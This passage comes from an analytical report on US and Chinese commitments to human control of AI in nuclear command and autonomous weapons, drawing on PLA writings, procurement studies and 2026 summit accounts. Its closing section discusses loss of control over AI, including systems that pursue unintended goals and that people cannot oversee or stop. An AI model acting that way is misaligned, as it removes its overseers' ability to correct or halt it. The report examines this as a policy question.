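| Transmission | The order travels to silos, submarines and mobile launchers | Choose the route and the units that receive it |
| Launch | Crews check the order and fire | Check the codes and fire without a crew |

The leader in this table is in a similar position to the officer with 300 targets, but has far less time to decide and many more lives are at stake. If the software falsely reports an attack, the leader can start a nuclear war by mistake even with complete control over the decision.

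The best-known false alarm shows why the steps before the final order matter. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged the alarm to be false and told his superiors. He was right, because the satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as missile launches. Petrov had no authority to use nuclear weapons, and he contributed only by assessing the alarm. A country could replace him with software and still comply fully with the Lima sentence, as long as its president gave the final order.

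The steps after the decision raise a different difficulty, because the sentence does not specify which human has control. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter in case an attack killed its leaders. Once a leader had switched it on, it monitored for signs of nuclear explosions and lost communications, and by most accounts it then left the launch order to a few officers in a bunker. A human would still have made the decision, but not the national leader most people have in mind. A fully automatic version would be harder to classify, because the government might argue that the leader had already decided by activating it, just as one could say that a commander controls a drone because he launched it.

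The 2022 pledge covers much more of the sequence than the Lima statement. "Informing" a decision includes detection, assessment and recommendation, and "executing" it includes transmission and launch. The pledge is still vague, since the three governments decide which actions are "critical", and "involvement" could mean an officer watching a screen. But a country that removed every officer in a role like Stanislav Petrov's would have trouble claiming to comply. The United States therefore accepted narrower wording in Lima than it had already adopted for itself.

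China is unlikely to accept that the statement's narrow wording also requires leaders to know what is happening when they decide to use nuclear weapons. One could argue that it does, because a leader with false information does not really control the decision. Campaigners use the same reasoning when they speak of "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons. But China rejected that phrase as vague in 2016, and nuclear weapons are its most sensitive.

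There is also a decent case for leaving the other steps open. Computers have processed warning data for decades, and people cannot monitor the whole planet for rocket plumes by eye. Software that distinguishes clouds from missiles better than the Soviet system did would make a disaster less likely. Keeping software out is neither possible nor desirable, so a sensible rule would specify how people check its reports. The Lima sentence contains no such rule, though a later agreement could add one.

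The sentence also does not cover conventional attacks that could lead to nuclear use. Suppose an AI system recommends sinking a submarine with an ordinary torpedo, and the submarine turns out to carry nuclear missiles. Nobody has decided to use a nuclear weapon, so the sentence does not apply. The submarine's owner may still conclude that a war on its nuclear forces has begun, and that it should use its remaining nuclear weapons while it still can.

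The General Assembly's 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command covers the command, control and communication systems of nuclear weapons, and so nearly every step in the table. The three governments that had made the broad pledge in 2022 voted against it, though they may have objected less to the principle than to a UN majority telling them how to run their nuclear command. China, which had accepted only the narrow sentence, did not vote against the resolution, but that falls well short of endorsing it.

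### Early warning and no first use

Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has promised not to use nuclear weapons first at any time or under any circumstances. For decades it also kept most of its warheads separate from its missiles. It planned to survive an attack and then retaliate, which might have taken hours or days. With such a posture, AI in the warning system matters little, because no launch would depend on a warning. By the time China was ready to fire, it would know whether nuclear explosions had occurred.

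The Pentagon thinks this posture is changing. In 2023 it estimated that China had 500 operational warheads and would probably have more than 1,000 by 2030, with much of the force at higher readiness, Asia Financial reported. Its 2025 assessment still projected 1,000 by the end of the decade (Ozimek, 2026, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*). Pentagon reports also describe a Chinese effort to develop "early warning counterstrike", in which China would detect incoming missiles and fire back before they landed. China has not published details of its arsenal, and Chinese academics told American counterparts in 2024 that its policies had not changed and that Western assessments were "exaggerations".

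If the Pentagon is right, China's leader could have only minutes to decide whether to launch. In this example, an incoming missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, which is realistic for a long-range missile, but the other numbers are invented. Detecting the missile takes 3 minutes, human analysts need 5 to assess the signal, and reaching the leader takes 4. Sending the order and firing takes another 5, and China's missiles must be gone at least 3 minutes before impact. That leaves the leader 10 minutes to decide.

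Now suppose a submarine fires from closer in and its missile arrives in 15 minutes. The same steps take 20, so the leader has no time to decide. A general might then propose software that cuts the time to assess the signal from 5 minutes to 1 and the time to launch the missiles from 5 to 2. The steps now take 13 minutes, which leaves the leader 2 minutes to decide. The new system arguably restores human control, because without it the leader had no time to make a decision. But he has to trust an assessment that no analyst has checked, and he barely has time to read it.

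Early warning counterstrike would also make China's no-first-use policy, which used to depend almost wholly on Chinese intentions, depend on sensors and software as well. China could reasonably say that firing after the enemy has launched is not first use, but this is true only if the warning is correct. If the warning is false, China will have used nuclear weapons first while sincerely believing that it was keeping its promise. The Lima sentence does not mention sensors or software.

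Chinese officials have a counterargument, since in 2024 they urged the other powers to adopt no first use too. If every nuclear state had made that promise and meant it, a lone warning of a surprise attack would be much less believable, and a leader would have good reason to wait. However, he would have to trust the other side's promise just when his own warning systems indicated that the other side had broken it.

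### Beijing in May, Washington in September

Xi and Donald Trump met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time. The early discussions were mostly about dangers other than nuclear command. During Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two sides would discuss "guardrails" for AI and that China was "substantially behind" (The Star, *Bessent to CNBC*, 2026). Semafor reported that he wanted best practices to keep AI models from "nonstate actors", such as terrorists or criminals.

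Keeping an AI model away from a third party is an easier subject for two rival powers than nuclear warning, because it requires neither military to give anything up. A rule on nuclear warning would apply to the most secret parts of both. Even so, Semafor found American opinion divided, and not along party lines. Some saw value in a channel but were wary of trusting China, and others thought that talking could backfire. Andy Kim, a Democratic senator and former diplomat, was open to the idea but wanted to see the details.

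Assessments of the May summit treated AI as a modest part of it. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) said the summit had put AI on a more pragmatic footing. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum from Stanford's DigiChina, one contributor counted the new boards for trade and investment among the summit's important but less noticed achievements. In July, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian said China was ready to carry out the two leaders' "important consensus" on AI, according to The Beijing News. He did not specify what the consensus was.

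In Washington in September, Xi told Trump that the two leading AI powers had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control, according to Moneycontrol's Hindi report. They agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026) and to hold a regular dialogue. The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". When a reporter asked about the term, the Chinese Foreign Ministry replied that the leaders had discussed AI in depth and that China took the American wording seriously, according to The Beijing News. But the ministry itself continued to use "artificial intelligence".

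The channel may also improve nuclear safety. Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng had worked on a dialogue in which each country could notify the other of AI-related threats, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. If an AI agent that nobody had aimed at China broke into a Chinese military network, Beijing might mistake it for the start of an attack, especially if the network carried early-warning data. An early call from Washington could prevent that mistake if the Chinese officials who received it believed it and could reach the people monitoring for attacks.

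Bessent had announced the launch of the new dialogue by 11 November, judging by a headline from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The presidents met again eight days later.

### What Xi and Trump agreed in Shenzhen

Xinhua's Chinese readout of the meeting on 19 November has one sentence on AI, which says that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI's safety risks, and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The sentence doesn't mention weapons or nuclear use, and China also uses the phrase about human control in its civilian AI policy.

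China's Shenzhen readout puts the sentence on human control of AI at the end of a paragraph of Xi's remarks, after trade, drugs and telephone fraud. A separate paragraph further down covers what both sides agreed, and its only item is an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The readout attributes human control of AI to Xi alone, whereas China's Lima readout had attributed the sentence on human control of nuclear use to both presidents. According to the Chinese account, Trump listed super intelligence, along with farm goods and energy, as an area for cooperation.

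Bessent gave CNBC a much stronger account the next day, but he worded it in three ways. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he required humans in "any military decisions", ruled out autonomy in "major military actions", and said both sides agreed "that no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

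These are three different rules. Requiring human involvement in every military decision would bar a warship from letting its guns fire automatically at incoming missiles, and neither navy would accept that. A ban on autonomy in major actions would allow the guns, and perhaps also a single drone that picks its own target in a minor skirmish. The rule about launching an operation is the loosest, because a general could order an offensive and leave every later choice of target to machines. Nuclear use would be a major military action under any definition, so Bessent's account would add little to the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, but it would also cover conventional war.

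Trump's descriptions were vaguer. He told NBC on 19 November that he and Xi thought it good to have at least minimal limits on AI. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he replied that they had not discussed definitions, according to HK01's *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* (張, 2026). At the White House the next day, he said that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He gave no details or date. If he had just settled a rule on autonomous military action, he would probably have described it as done.

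VOA notes that no written statement after the talks contained the agreement Bessent described. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* says that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement, and that they would still have to decide which operations count as major. The guest list also does not suggest a negotiation over military rules. Taiwan's United Daily News lists seven US and eight Chinese officials who accompanied the presidents, including finance ministers, foreign ministers and trade officials, but nobody from either defence ministry or the PLA.

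Bessent's account could still be true. He was in the delegation, and both presidents command their armed forces, so they could reach an understanding without a general present. Most likely, Xi and Trump agreed in general terms that people should stay in charge of AI, and Bessent took this to cover military use, an interpretation Trump may well share. Until Beijing puts something similar in writing, his account remains an American description of a Chinese commitment, and other governments could not fairly accuse China of breaking it.

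On the same afternoon, the two presidents and Vladimir Putin issued a written declaration that covered nuclear weapons. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text. In one of its four points, the leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation, but set no date for it. The other three points cover UN reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials. The declaration does not mention AI.

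Trump had hoped for more. Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) quotes Bessent describing a "very robust discussion" about containing the growth of nuclear weapons, and Trump said on the flight home that Xi agreed with him about limits. According to United Daily News, he also said it is hard for anyone with 4,000 warheads to offer to give up half. China has always refused three-way talks on reductions, on the ground that Washington and Moscow each have far more warheads than it does. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) shows that China kept this position in Shenzhen.

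The Lima sentence on human control of nuclear use concerns both AI and nuclear weapons, but neither US–China dialogue explicitly covers the two together. The announced aims of the AI dialogue do not include nuclear command, and the founding text of the promised dialogue on nuclear risk does not mention AI. The two governments could include the sentence in the US–China action plan or in a written statement at the G20 summit that the United States is due to host in December 2026. A written statement from both governments there would also settle whether Bessent had reported Xi correctly.

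### Whether the promise is worth having

A sceptic would say that in the Lima sentence Xi gave up only something he had no intention of doing. No nuclear power has announced a wish to let a computer start a nuclear war, and China's leadership is among the least likely to want that, because the party is so attached to central control. A sceptic would add that nobody can check whether Xi keeps his word, because the evidence is in software and standing orders that China will never show Americans. They would also object that the sentence does not cover the steps where AI is most likely to be used.

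China resisted the sentence for months, which suggests that agreeing to it involved some concession, probably a diplomatic one. China has avoided anything that looks like nuclear arms control with the United States, and a joint position on nuclear decision-making, however limited, is a small step in that direction. Sceptics can fairly reply that China then went no further.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the statement an important first step towards dealing with a long-term risk, according to The Public's Radio. Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) quotes the American side as arguing that it also showed how two competitors could still work together responsibly. Defenders of such statements add that a shared norm is useful even without inspectors, because officials in each government can cite it when a contractor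 offers to automate too much, and because it makes Russia's failure to say the same more conspicuous.

Earlier nuclear declarations offer evidence for both sides. Ronald Reagan used the line that a nuclear war cannot be won in 1984, as Ozimek recalls, and it entered a joint US-Soviet statement in November 1985. That line was as unverifiable as the Lima sentence, but two years later Washington and Moscow signed a treaty that eliminated a class of missiles and let inspectors into each other's bases. The five NPT nuclear powers repeated the line in January 2022, and less than two months later Russia invaded Ukraine and put its nuclear forces on special alert. The 1985 statement came from two leaders who wanted an agreement and already had negotiators working on one, conditions that were absent in 2022.

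By that comparison, 2026 is closer to 2022. Putin said after the Shenzhen meeting that the declaration had no ambitious goals and that nobody would have to comply with it, according to The Korea Times. Daryl Kimball, who runs the Arms Control Association in Washington, welcomed the line on nuclear war but said that "we need much more than rhetoric". However, Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, promised that the three countries would keep coordinating at working level. This coordination is worth watching because working-level officials are the ones who could turn a sentence into something more precise.

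China asks other countries to trust its no-first-use promise, which no inspector can verify, so it can hardly dismiss the Lima sentence on human control as mere words. American officials have long doubted the Chinese promise for that reason, and they should apply the same doubt to a sentence they negotiated themselves. Both commitments are more credible if weapons and procedures fit them. No first use was easier to believe when warheads were in storage than it is with missiles ready to fire on warning.

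A similar approach could make the Lima statement more believable without either side revealing its software. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war, and that governments should do "this homework before paying a terrible price". Chinese and US officials could work through a simulated false alarm together and compare who would review it and in what order. They could tell each other whether an officer examines the raw signal before a warning goes to the leadership, and whether two kinds of sensor have to agree first, as the United States has long preferred. China could lie, but inventing a whole procedure and keeping it consistent with what satellites and defectors reveal would be harder than repeating one sentence.

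## What the Chinese military writes, buys and builds

Researchers outside China learn what the PLA does with AI mainly from articles by its officers, notices inviting companies to supply it, and the weapons that China displays, tests or sells. An article shows what an officer is allowed to argue in public, but not what his unit does. A procurement notice shows that some part of the PLA wanted a product, but not whether it arrived or worked. Spectators at an air show can see that a weapon exists, but not which decisions its software makes.

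### Intelligentized war and who commands it

The PLA calls war fought with AI "intelligentized". It describes its modernisation in three stages: mechanisation brought in machines, "informatization" connected them through networks, and "intelligentization" adds AI. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, argues that China's National Defense University completed a change of doctrine with its *Science of Military Strategy 2020*, which made intelligentized war the main model of future conflict. AI appeals to the PLA largely because of its speed. The PLA plans to paralyse an enemy by striking its communications, sensors and command posts. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, describe how the PLA wants AI to find such weak points and shorten the time between seeing a target and acting.

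Speed is also the best military argument for leaving people out of firing decisions, since having an officer approve every shot slows everything down. PLA Daily, the military's own newspaper, has printed both sides. *The PRC considers military AI ethics* (Metcalf, 2022) describes a 2021 column there on whether unmanned systems would take the leading role in future wars. One contributor, Liang, expected machines to do nearly all the fighting, with very few human casualties. The other, Hong, answered that people must keep the "right to fire" and that more intelligent weapons would need more high-level commanders. The column endorsed neither view, and because the Communist Party vets PLA Daily, Metcalf infers that the PLA was still undecided.

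Even Hong's position leaves a lot to machines. He accepted that the battlefield might be unmanned as long as people controlled the combat. Control could mean approving each attack or only commanding the operation, and other PLA writers have leaned towards the looser reading. In April 2022, CNA described a PLA Daily article that called supervision by a human "on the loop" the trend for intelligentized command systems. In another PLA Daily article, a naval researcher argued that people would remain integral to unmanned operations because they develop the technology, plan the operation and carry it out. If planning counts as control, people could exercise most of their control before the operation begins.

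PLA authors have also written about the risks. Specialists at the PLA's Academy of Military Science asked in 2019 who would be responsible if a weapon destroyed a civilian target by mistake. Wu and Qiao warned in PLA Daily in 2020 that intelligentized weapons could make wars easier to start. They also feared that responsibility for a mistake would be very hard to assign because it would be spread across designers, producers, managers, users and supervisors. Zhang and Yang, at the National University of Defense Technology, concluded in 2021 that the best system at present combines machine automation with human judgement.

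Metcalf explains that PLA researchers often raise a worry by summarising Western scholars who share it, because only the Party may recommend policy. Zhang and Yang cited only foreign publications. An officer who writes about American fears of unaccountable weapons may therefore be expressing Chinese fears, or may just be reviewing the literature.

The Party's demand for absolute control over the armed forces gives the PLA another reason to distrust autonomy. According to Metcalf, the PLA's hardest problem is how to benefit from autonomous weapons while preserving that control. *China and the Ethics of Military AI* (Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson 2026), which maps the Chinese debate across official, military and academic sources, also identifies Party-led human control as one of the debate's defining principles. Kania illustrated the worry in 2018 with a Chinese chatbot whose operators took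 it offline after it answered "No" when asked whether it loved the Communist Party. This worry gives the Party a strong motive to avoid weapons that nobody can stop, but no more motive than any other government has to avoid weapons that obey orders and mistake a bus for a target.

The 2011 entry on AI weapons in the PLA's military dictionary describes weapons that fall outside the diplomats' definition of a LAWS. According to the entry, such a weapon often includes systems for managing information and assisting decisions, as well as those that carry out the mission. Software that recommends targets can therefore be part of a weapon in the PLA's own terminology, so China's 2021 demand for human control of weapons could cover it. The entry is old, but other delegations could reasonably ask whether China still accepts it.

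The PLA has no known published rule on how much control people must keep over autonomous weapons, whereas the Pentagon has a public directive on these weapons. In 2022, Metcalf found no public official PLA policy on the ethics of military AI. *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2023) found no publicly accessible Chinese law or other measure banning the development of autonomous weapons, and little information on whether the PLA was working on its own prohibitions. Both findings are at least three years old, and the PLA treats its plans for new technology as state secrets, so it may well have secret rules, which could restrain Chinese officers but would not reassure outsiders.

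### What the PLA asks companies to supply

The largest study of what the PLA wants from AI comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They used keywords and a language model to find these in a larger collection, then read a large subset themselves. They defined "AI-related" broadly, including data labelling, virtual reality and smart manufacturing, so the total is not a count of AI weapons.

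The sample leaves out most of what would matter for a ban. It contains no classified documents, and the researchers found no requests for major weapons. They left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles to later studies. Their quotations are hard to check because the notices have since gone offline and the researchers do not cite individual ones, given their sensitivity.

The study is better evidence on decision-support systems than on autonomous weapons. American doctrine divides targeting into finding a target, fixing its location and identity, tracking it, choosing a weapon and a moment, attacking, and assessing the damage. Most of the PLA's targeting requests concerned finding, fixing and tracking, and a few concerned assessing damage. The PLA wanted software to recognise camouflaged people, identify submarines by sound and combine satellite pictures with video. It asked for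 much less help with choosing the weapon and attacking. This could mean that the PLA wants people to make those decisions, or that it buys attack software through classified contracts.

Some of the software the PLA requested would keep operating after a person had fired the weapon. The PLA asked for help guiding torpedoes towards their targets and for technology to let missiles distinguish targets from background clutter. In both cases, an officer can choose the target before launch, so the machine does not have to. But if the seeker misidentifies a trawler as a frigate in the last few seconds, the weapon could hit the trawler even though the officer chose the frigate.

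One notice sought a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once, over distances of more than 200 miles. The study does not say that the aircraft would be armed, and a large staff might share the work. If one operator needed five seconds to check each aircraft, as in the earlier example of a drone attack, checking all 80 would take her almost seven minutes. Unless the aircraft were doing something slow, such as relaying radio signals, she would be supervising the group's general behaviour rather than individual decisions.

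The PLA has a particular reason to want such software, because it lacks confidence in its officers' decision-making. Probasco and colleagues think it hopes AI will compensate. Kania argued that this distrust of subordinates may make the PLA wary of weapons that act on their own. But it can also make decision-support software more attractive, because a headquarters that doubts its junior officers may prefer software it has approved. An officer who knows this will be slow to overrule the software.

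The PLA also requested programs that would follow news, social media and business data and predict unrest or political tension abroad, partly to support strategic decisions. The researchers warn that the United States may have to rethink how it sends signals to a government that relies on such programs. If a warship turned back to show restraint, for example, the software could classify the move as preparation for an attack.

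The PLA's requests do not show what it adopted. Many had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, so they were probably trials, and the researchers had no information on how well the resulting systems worked. Award notices are stronger evidence because they show that somebody won a contract, though not that the product worked. CSET has studied 2,857 award notices from the same two years, about a third of the number of requests. That ratio is not a success rate, because the two collections do not match requests to awards.

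Later reporting has concentrated on large language models. In October 2025, Reuters published a review of hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records. According to Taiwan News, the review found about a dozen tenders that year in which PLA-affiliated organisations named models from DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company. That is few compared with CSET's thousands, but the number was rising, and DroneXL (2025) reported that new military applications appeared regularly. China's defence ministry and DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions.

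These models mostly appear in planning and command. In April 2026, Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* described a request for a DeepSeek-enabled system to command a cluster of unmanned vehicles. Unlike with older command software, an officer might give an instruction in ordinary Chinese and leave the model to divide the work among the vehicles. The officer would still be in command, but might not know how the model had interpreted a vague order until the vehicles moved.

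Claims about speed deserve particular suspicion. Xi'an Technological University reported that its DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield situations in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners, but Reuters could not confirm this, according to IBTimes UK. The human figure is about 17 seconds per situation, so either a large team was working in parallel or each assessment was very simple. A fast answer has military value only if it is right, and the published claim does not cover accuracy.

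### Swarms, loitering munitions and uncrewed aircraft

On 13 April 2018, the day China's diplomats called for a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. Kania reported that the air force wanted to evaluate progress on swarms and explore new ideas for using them in combat. The two announcements are compatible, because the proposed ban did not cover development. Such a contest takes more than a day to organise, so the timing was probably a coincidence. The contest still shows that the air force was encouraging this technology while the diplomats were warning about it.

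"Fully autonomous" can mean several things in an announcement like this. Drones might take off, keep formation and avoid each other without a pilot, which is difficult but harmless. They might also search an area and then report what they find, attack it after an operator agrees, or attack it without approval. Only the last raises the main question in Geneva. *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation* (Kania, 2020) observes that the boundary between a precise "smart weapon" and a partly or fully autonomous one is contested.

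Even a weapon's use in war may not establish whether it can attack without human control. In March 2021, a UN panel suggested that Turkish-made Kargu-2 loitering munitions had hunted retreating fighters in Libya without direct human control. The manufacturer's chief executive said the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pushed the button. Bode and colleagues consider the matter hard to verify. Outsiders know far less about most Chinese weapons than the panel knew about the Kargu-2.

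China has displayed many machines that might be autonomous in the stronger sense. Its parade in September 2025 featured uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater drones and autonomous combat aircraft meant to fly alongside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. Earlier that year the state arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that can carry out combat-support operations by itself at 50 kilometres an hour, according to TechCentral's *How Beijing's army of robot dogs and AI drones could redefine warfare* (2025). NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms* reports a PLA tender from November 2024 for robot dogs that would scout in packs and clear explosives, though Reuters could not establish whether any were delivered. The table separates what makers or observers have reported from what is still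 unknown.

| System | Reported ability or evidence | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| CH-901, CM-501 and WS-43 loitering munitions | Fly by themselves, and identify and locate targets | Whether a person must approve the attack |
| CH-4 armed drone | Flies long missions with little human intervention | How far its software can take over from the crew |
| Norinco P60 vehicle | Drives itself on combat-support tasks | Whether it would carry weapons, and who would fire them |
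| Armed robot dogs | Appear in state media images of drills | Whether a soldier or software aims and fires |
| Drone swarms | Track targets by themselves, according to patents, tenders and papers | Whether any unit has such a swarm |
| Combat aircraft that accompany piloted jets | Appeared in the 2025 parade | Whether they can attack without the pilot's approval |

The CH-4 drone is uncrewed, but humans still control it. China has exported it to several countries, including Iraq, where crews on the ground fly it and fire its missiles. The loitering munitions are closer to the weapons that worry campaigners because they can find and identify targets, which is most of what a machine has to do before it can attack without approval.

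None of these reports establishes that a Chinese weapon has chosen and attacked a target by itself. They do not rule out such a weapon either, since the PLA would be unlikely to publicise one while Chinese diplomats were calling for human control. One can say with confidence only that China is building the components: machines that navigate, recognise objects, share information and carry explosives.

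Research on urban warfare is the most awkward part of the record for China's diplomats. CSET's *Machines in the Alleyways* summarises an article in The Diplomat about PLA-linked work on lethal autonomous swarms that could strike with minimal human oversight in urban warfare, particularly in a conflict over Taiwan. Buildings block radio signals, so an army has a strong practical reason to let drones act alone in a city. But cities are also where drones are most likely to encounter civilians, and where it is hardest to weigh harm to civilians against military gain. Such weapons would have trouble meeting the conditions China set in 2022 for acceptable autonomous weapons, because an operator cannot suspend a drone that is out of radio contact.

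China's military AI research is still a long way from producing working weapons. Cheung (2025) told a US congressional commission that the PLA was developing drone swarms, robotic infantry and autonomous decision systems, but that China's robotics industry still depended on foreign suppliers for components including advanced AI chips and torque sensors. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* drew on 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and found that defence experts saw AI as a unique chance to catch up with or overtake the United States, but also described serious obstacles to developing and fielding it.

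### Why the words and the weapons differ

The difference between what China says and what it builds is smaller than critics often suggest. China never promised not to develop autonomous weapons, and its definition of them excludes nearly everything in the table. Two narrower tensions remain. China warned in 2016 that developing LAWS, as well as using them, would make war more likely. It has also asked other countries to ensure that people can suspend weapons at any time, while PLA-linked researchers work on drones for places where nobody could suspend them.

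Kania argued in 2018 that China was being deliberately ambiguous so that it could support the campaign to ban autonomous weapons while staying free to build them. She connected this with the PLA's idea of "legal warfare", which treats law as a way to weaken an opponent's position more than as a limit on one's own. Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson similarly find that China uses ambiguity strategically to balance international cooperation against national security. China's drafting fits this view well, since it has left "human control" undefined for years and its five characteristics can be read as either an open or a closed list.

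But the wording may not be deliberately vague. Governments also write vaguely when they have not made up their minds, and the PLA Daily debate suggests that the PLA had not. In 2022, China gave another reason for its narrow definition. Much of the technology behind LAWS also has civilian uses, and China argued that a broader discussion would therefore raise more disagreements and make any result harder to reach. The argument is self-interested, since China has a large AI industry, but it has some merit.

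A related explanation is that China wants to embarrass or restrain its rivals. Kania wondered whether China hoped to put pressure on the United States and other democracies, whose militaries have to worry more about public opinion. According to Bode and colleagues, many Chinese analysts have seen the United States as the leader in military AI and robotics since its quick victory over Iraq in 1991 and its later drone campaigns. A ban might hold back a stronger opponent. The Takshashila Institution's *Behind Beijing's proposal to regulate military applications of AI* suggests a milder explanation, that China mainly wants to look like a responsible power.

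Some of China's public statements are meant to put pressure on the United States, but China does not appear to be making a serious attempt to restrict American weapons. The ban it proposed is so narrow that it would barely affect them, and China has not pushed very hard for it. Bode and her co-authors observed GGE meetings and saw no clear urgency in the Chinese delegation about a binding instrument. China could expect its proposal to improve its reputation somewhat, but not to bring much military advantage.

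There is some evidence that China's concern is sincere. Wu and Qiao warned PLA readers that wars could become easier to start, as Chinese diplomats had warned foreign governments in 2016. Their article was public and the Party had vetted it, but its main audience was Chinese soldiers, and China has little reason to convince them that it supports arms control. Lawfare reports that Chinese scholars increasingly expect military AI to make conventional conflicts harder to control and nuclear clashes more likely. It also found no sign that Beijing would soon change its official guidance on military crises. Chinese officials could agree with the scholars and still conclude that falling behind the United States was the greater danger.

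In a 2023 study, Qiao-Franco and Bode explain the inconsistency by examining competing practices in China's economy, science and technology, defence and diplomacy. They argue that each area produces its own idea of how much control people should keep, and find that the Chinese understanding of human–machine interaction is not clear-cut. Officials promoting AI as an industry have reason to keep limits away from useful technology, while a commander wants weapons that are fast but controllable, and a diplomat needs language that other states will accept. On this account, China's position results from several institutions with different aims, and nobody necessarily designed it as a whole.

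This explains the inconsistencies in the record, including the dictionary's definition and the unfortunate timing of the swarm contest, but it is less convincing as a complete explanation. The Foreign Ministry and the PLA both answer to the Party leadership, which has had years to notice and resolve the difference between their positions. The diplomatic papers would also allow nearly every weapon the PLA is known to want, which would be very unlikely if the military had no influence on the drafting. The two institutions probably disagree about emphasis but agree that diplomats should not concede anything important.

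Chinese experts describe the obstacles to arms control more plainly than the official papers do. Liu Yangyue, an associate professor at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, writes that major powers still have strong strategic incentives to develop and use autonomous weapons, which makes them less willing to accept substantial arms control. He sees little prospect of a concrete control regime and thinks non-binding norms, or "soft law", are more feasible. He thinks China could play a more positive part in creating these norms while protecting its strategic interests. His view of a treaty is more pessimistic than China's official position, which still favours a binding instrument at some future date.

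Some Chinese experts have also proposed classifying weapons more finely than their government does. *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*, by former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying and retired US general John Allen, reports a Chinese suggestion to grade weapons on five levels, from semi-automated to fully automated, so that governments could identify the human role at each level. Governments could use such a scale to set rules for the highly automated drones that the PLA is trying to build, which China's proposed ban doesn't cover.

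Liu's account needs the fewest assumptions about secret intentions. A government can honestly say that autonomous weapons are dangerous while building its own because it expects its rivals to build them. This is how arms races ordinarily work, and it applies to Washington as much as to Beijing. It makes China's support for a treaty believable but weak, because that support lasts only as long as the treaty doesn't require China to give up anything it thinks the United States would keep.

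## Human control of weapons and loss of control over AI

An army that builds drones because its rivals do may still be able to control them. A separate worry is that people could lose control of an AI system, whether or not it is part of a weapon, and be unable to direct, correct or stop it. Chinese officials use "human control" for both problems, and Xi's statement in Shenzhen that AI must always remain under human control could refer to either. Whether China has one concern or two depends on who is supposed to control which systems.

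### Operators, leaders and everyone else

A weapon operator is responsible for one machine or a group of them for minutes or hours. If she loses control, the machine may kill the wrong people. A stop command or a requirement for her approval can prevent those deaths.

The Lima sentence assigns the nuclear decision to humans but does not cover whether humans can control AI systems. A government could break the promise by instructing a program to launch under certain conditions, even if the program worked exactly as instructed. It could also keep the promise while AI systems elsewhere in the country ignored their instructions.

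Human control over AI in general is harder to picture than control over a weapon, because there is no single operator or off switch. Companies, ministries and households run many copies of the same models. People lose control if a system pursues a goal that nobody intended and nobody can stop it. Such a system can do harm without using weapons.

Chinese writers have only recently tried to define loss of control (失控) over AI. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), by the military lawyer Li Qiang, notes that Chinese literature had no established definition of the term. Li proposes that control is lost when either the system does not operate according to the objectives people intended or people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene.

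The first alternative in Li's definition is very broad. It covers a drone that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, because the drone has not done what its makers intended, even if the operator could easily have stopped it. On that definition, ordinary targeting errors and an AI that escapes its makers' control are the same kind of problem, and China has a single concern. The second alternative, people's inability to intervene, is closer to what most researchers fear, and a targeting error doesn't necessarily involve it.

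Li also borrows two tests that help decide, in international law, whether a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it pays, trains or equips the group and also organises, coordinates or plans its military actions. "Effective control" requires proof that the state directly ordered the specific act. Li suggests applying these tests with an AI system in place of the armed group. A commander who equips a drone and plans its mission would then have overall control of it, but effective control only of the strikes he ordered.

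This is more precise than anything in China's official papers, and a treaty could use it to assign responsibility for a strike. It is less useful for preventing a strike, because an army could have overall control, in Li's sense, of a weapon that it could not stop, just as a government can plan a militia's campaign and still be unable to call off an attack.

### How the civilian texts describe human control

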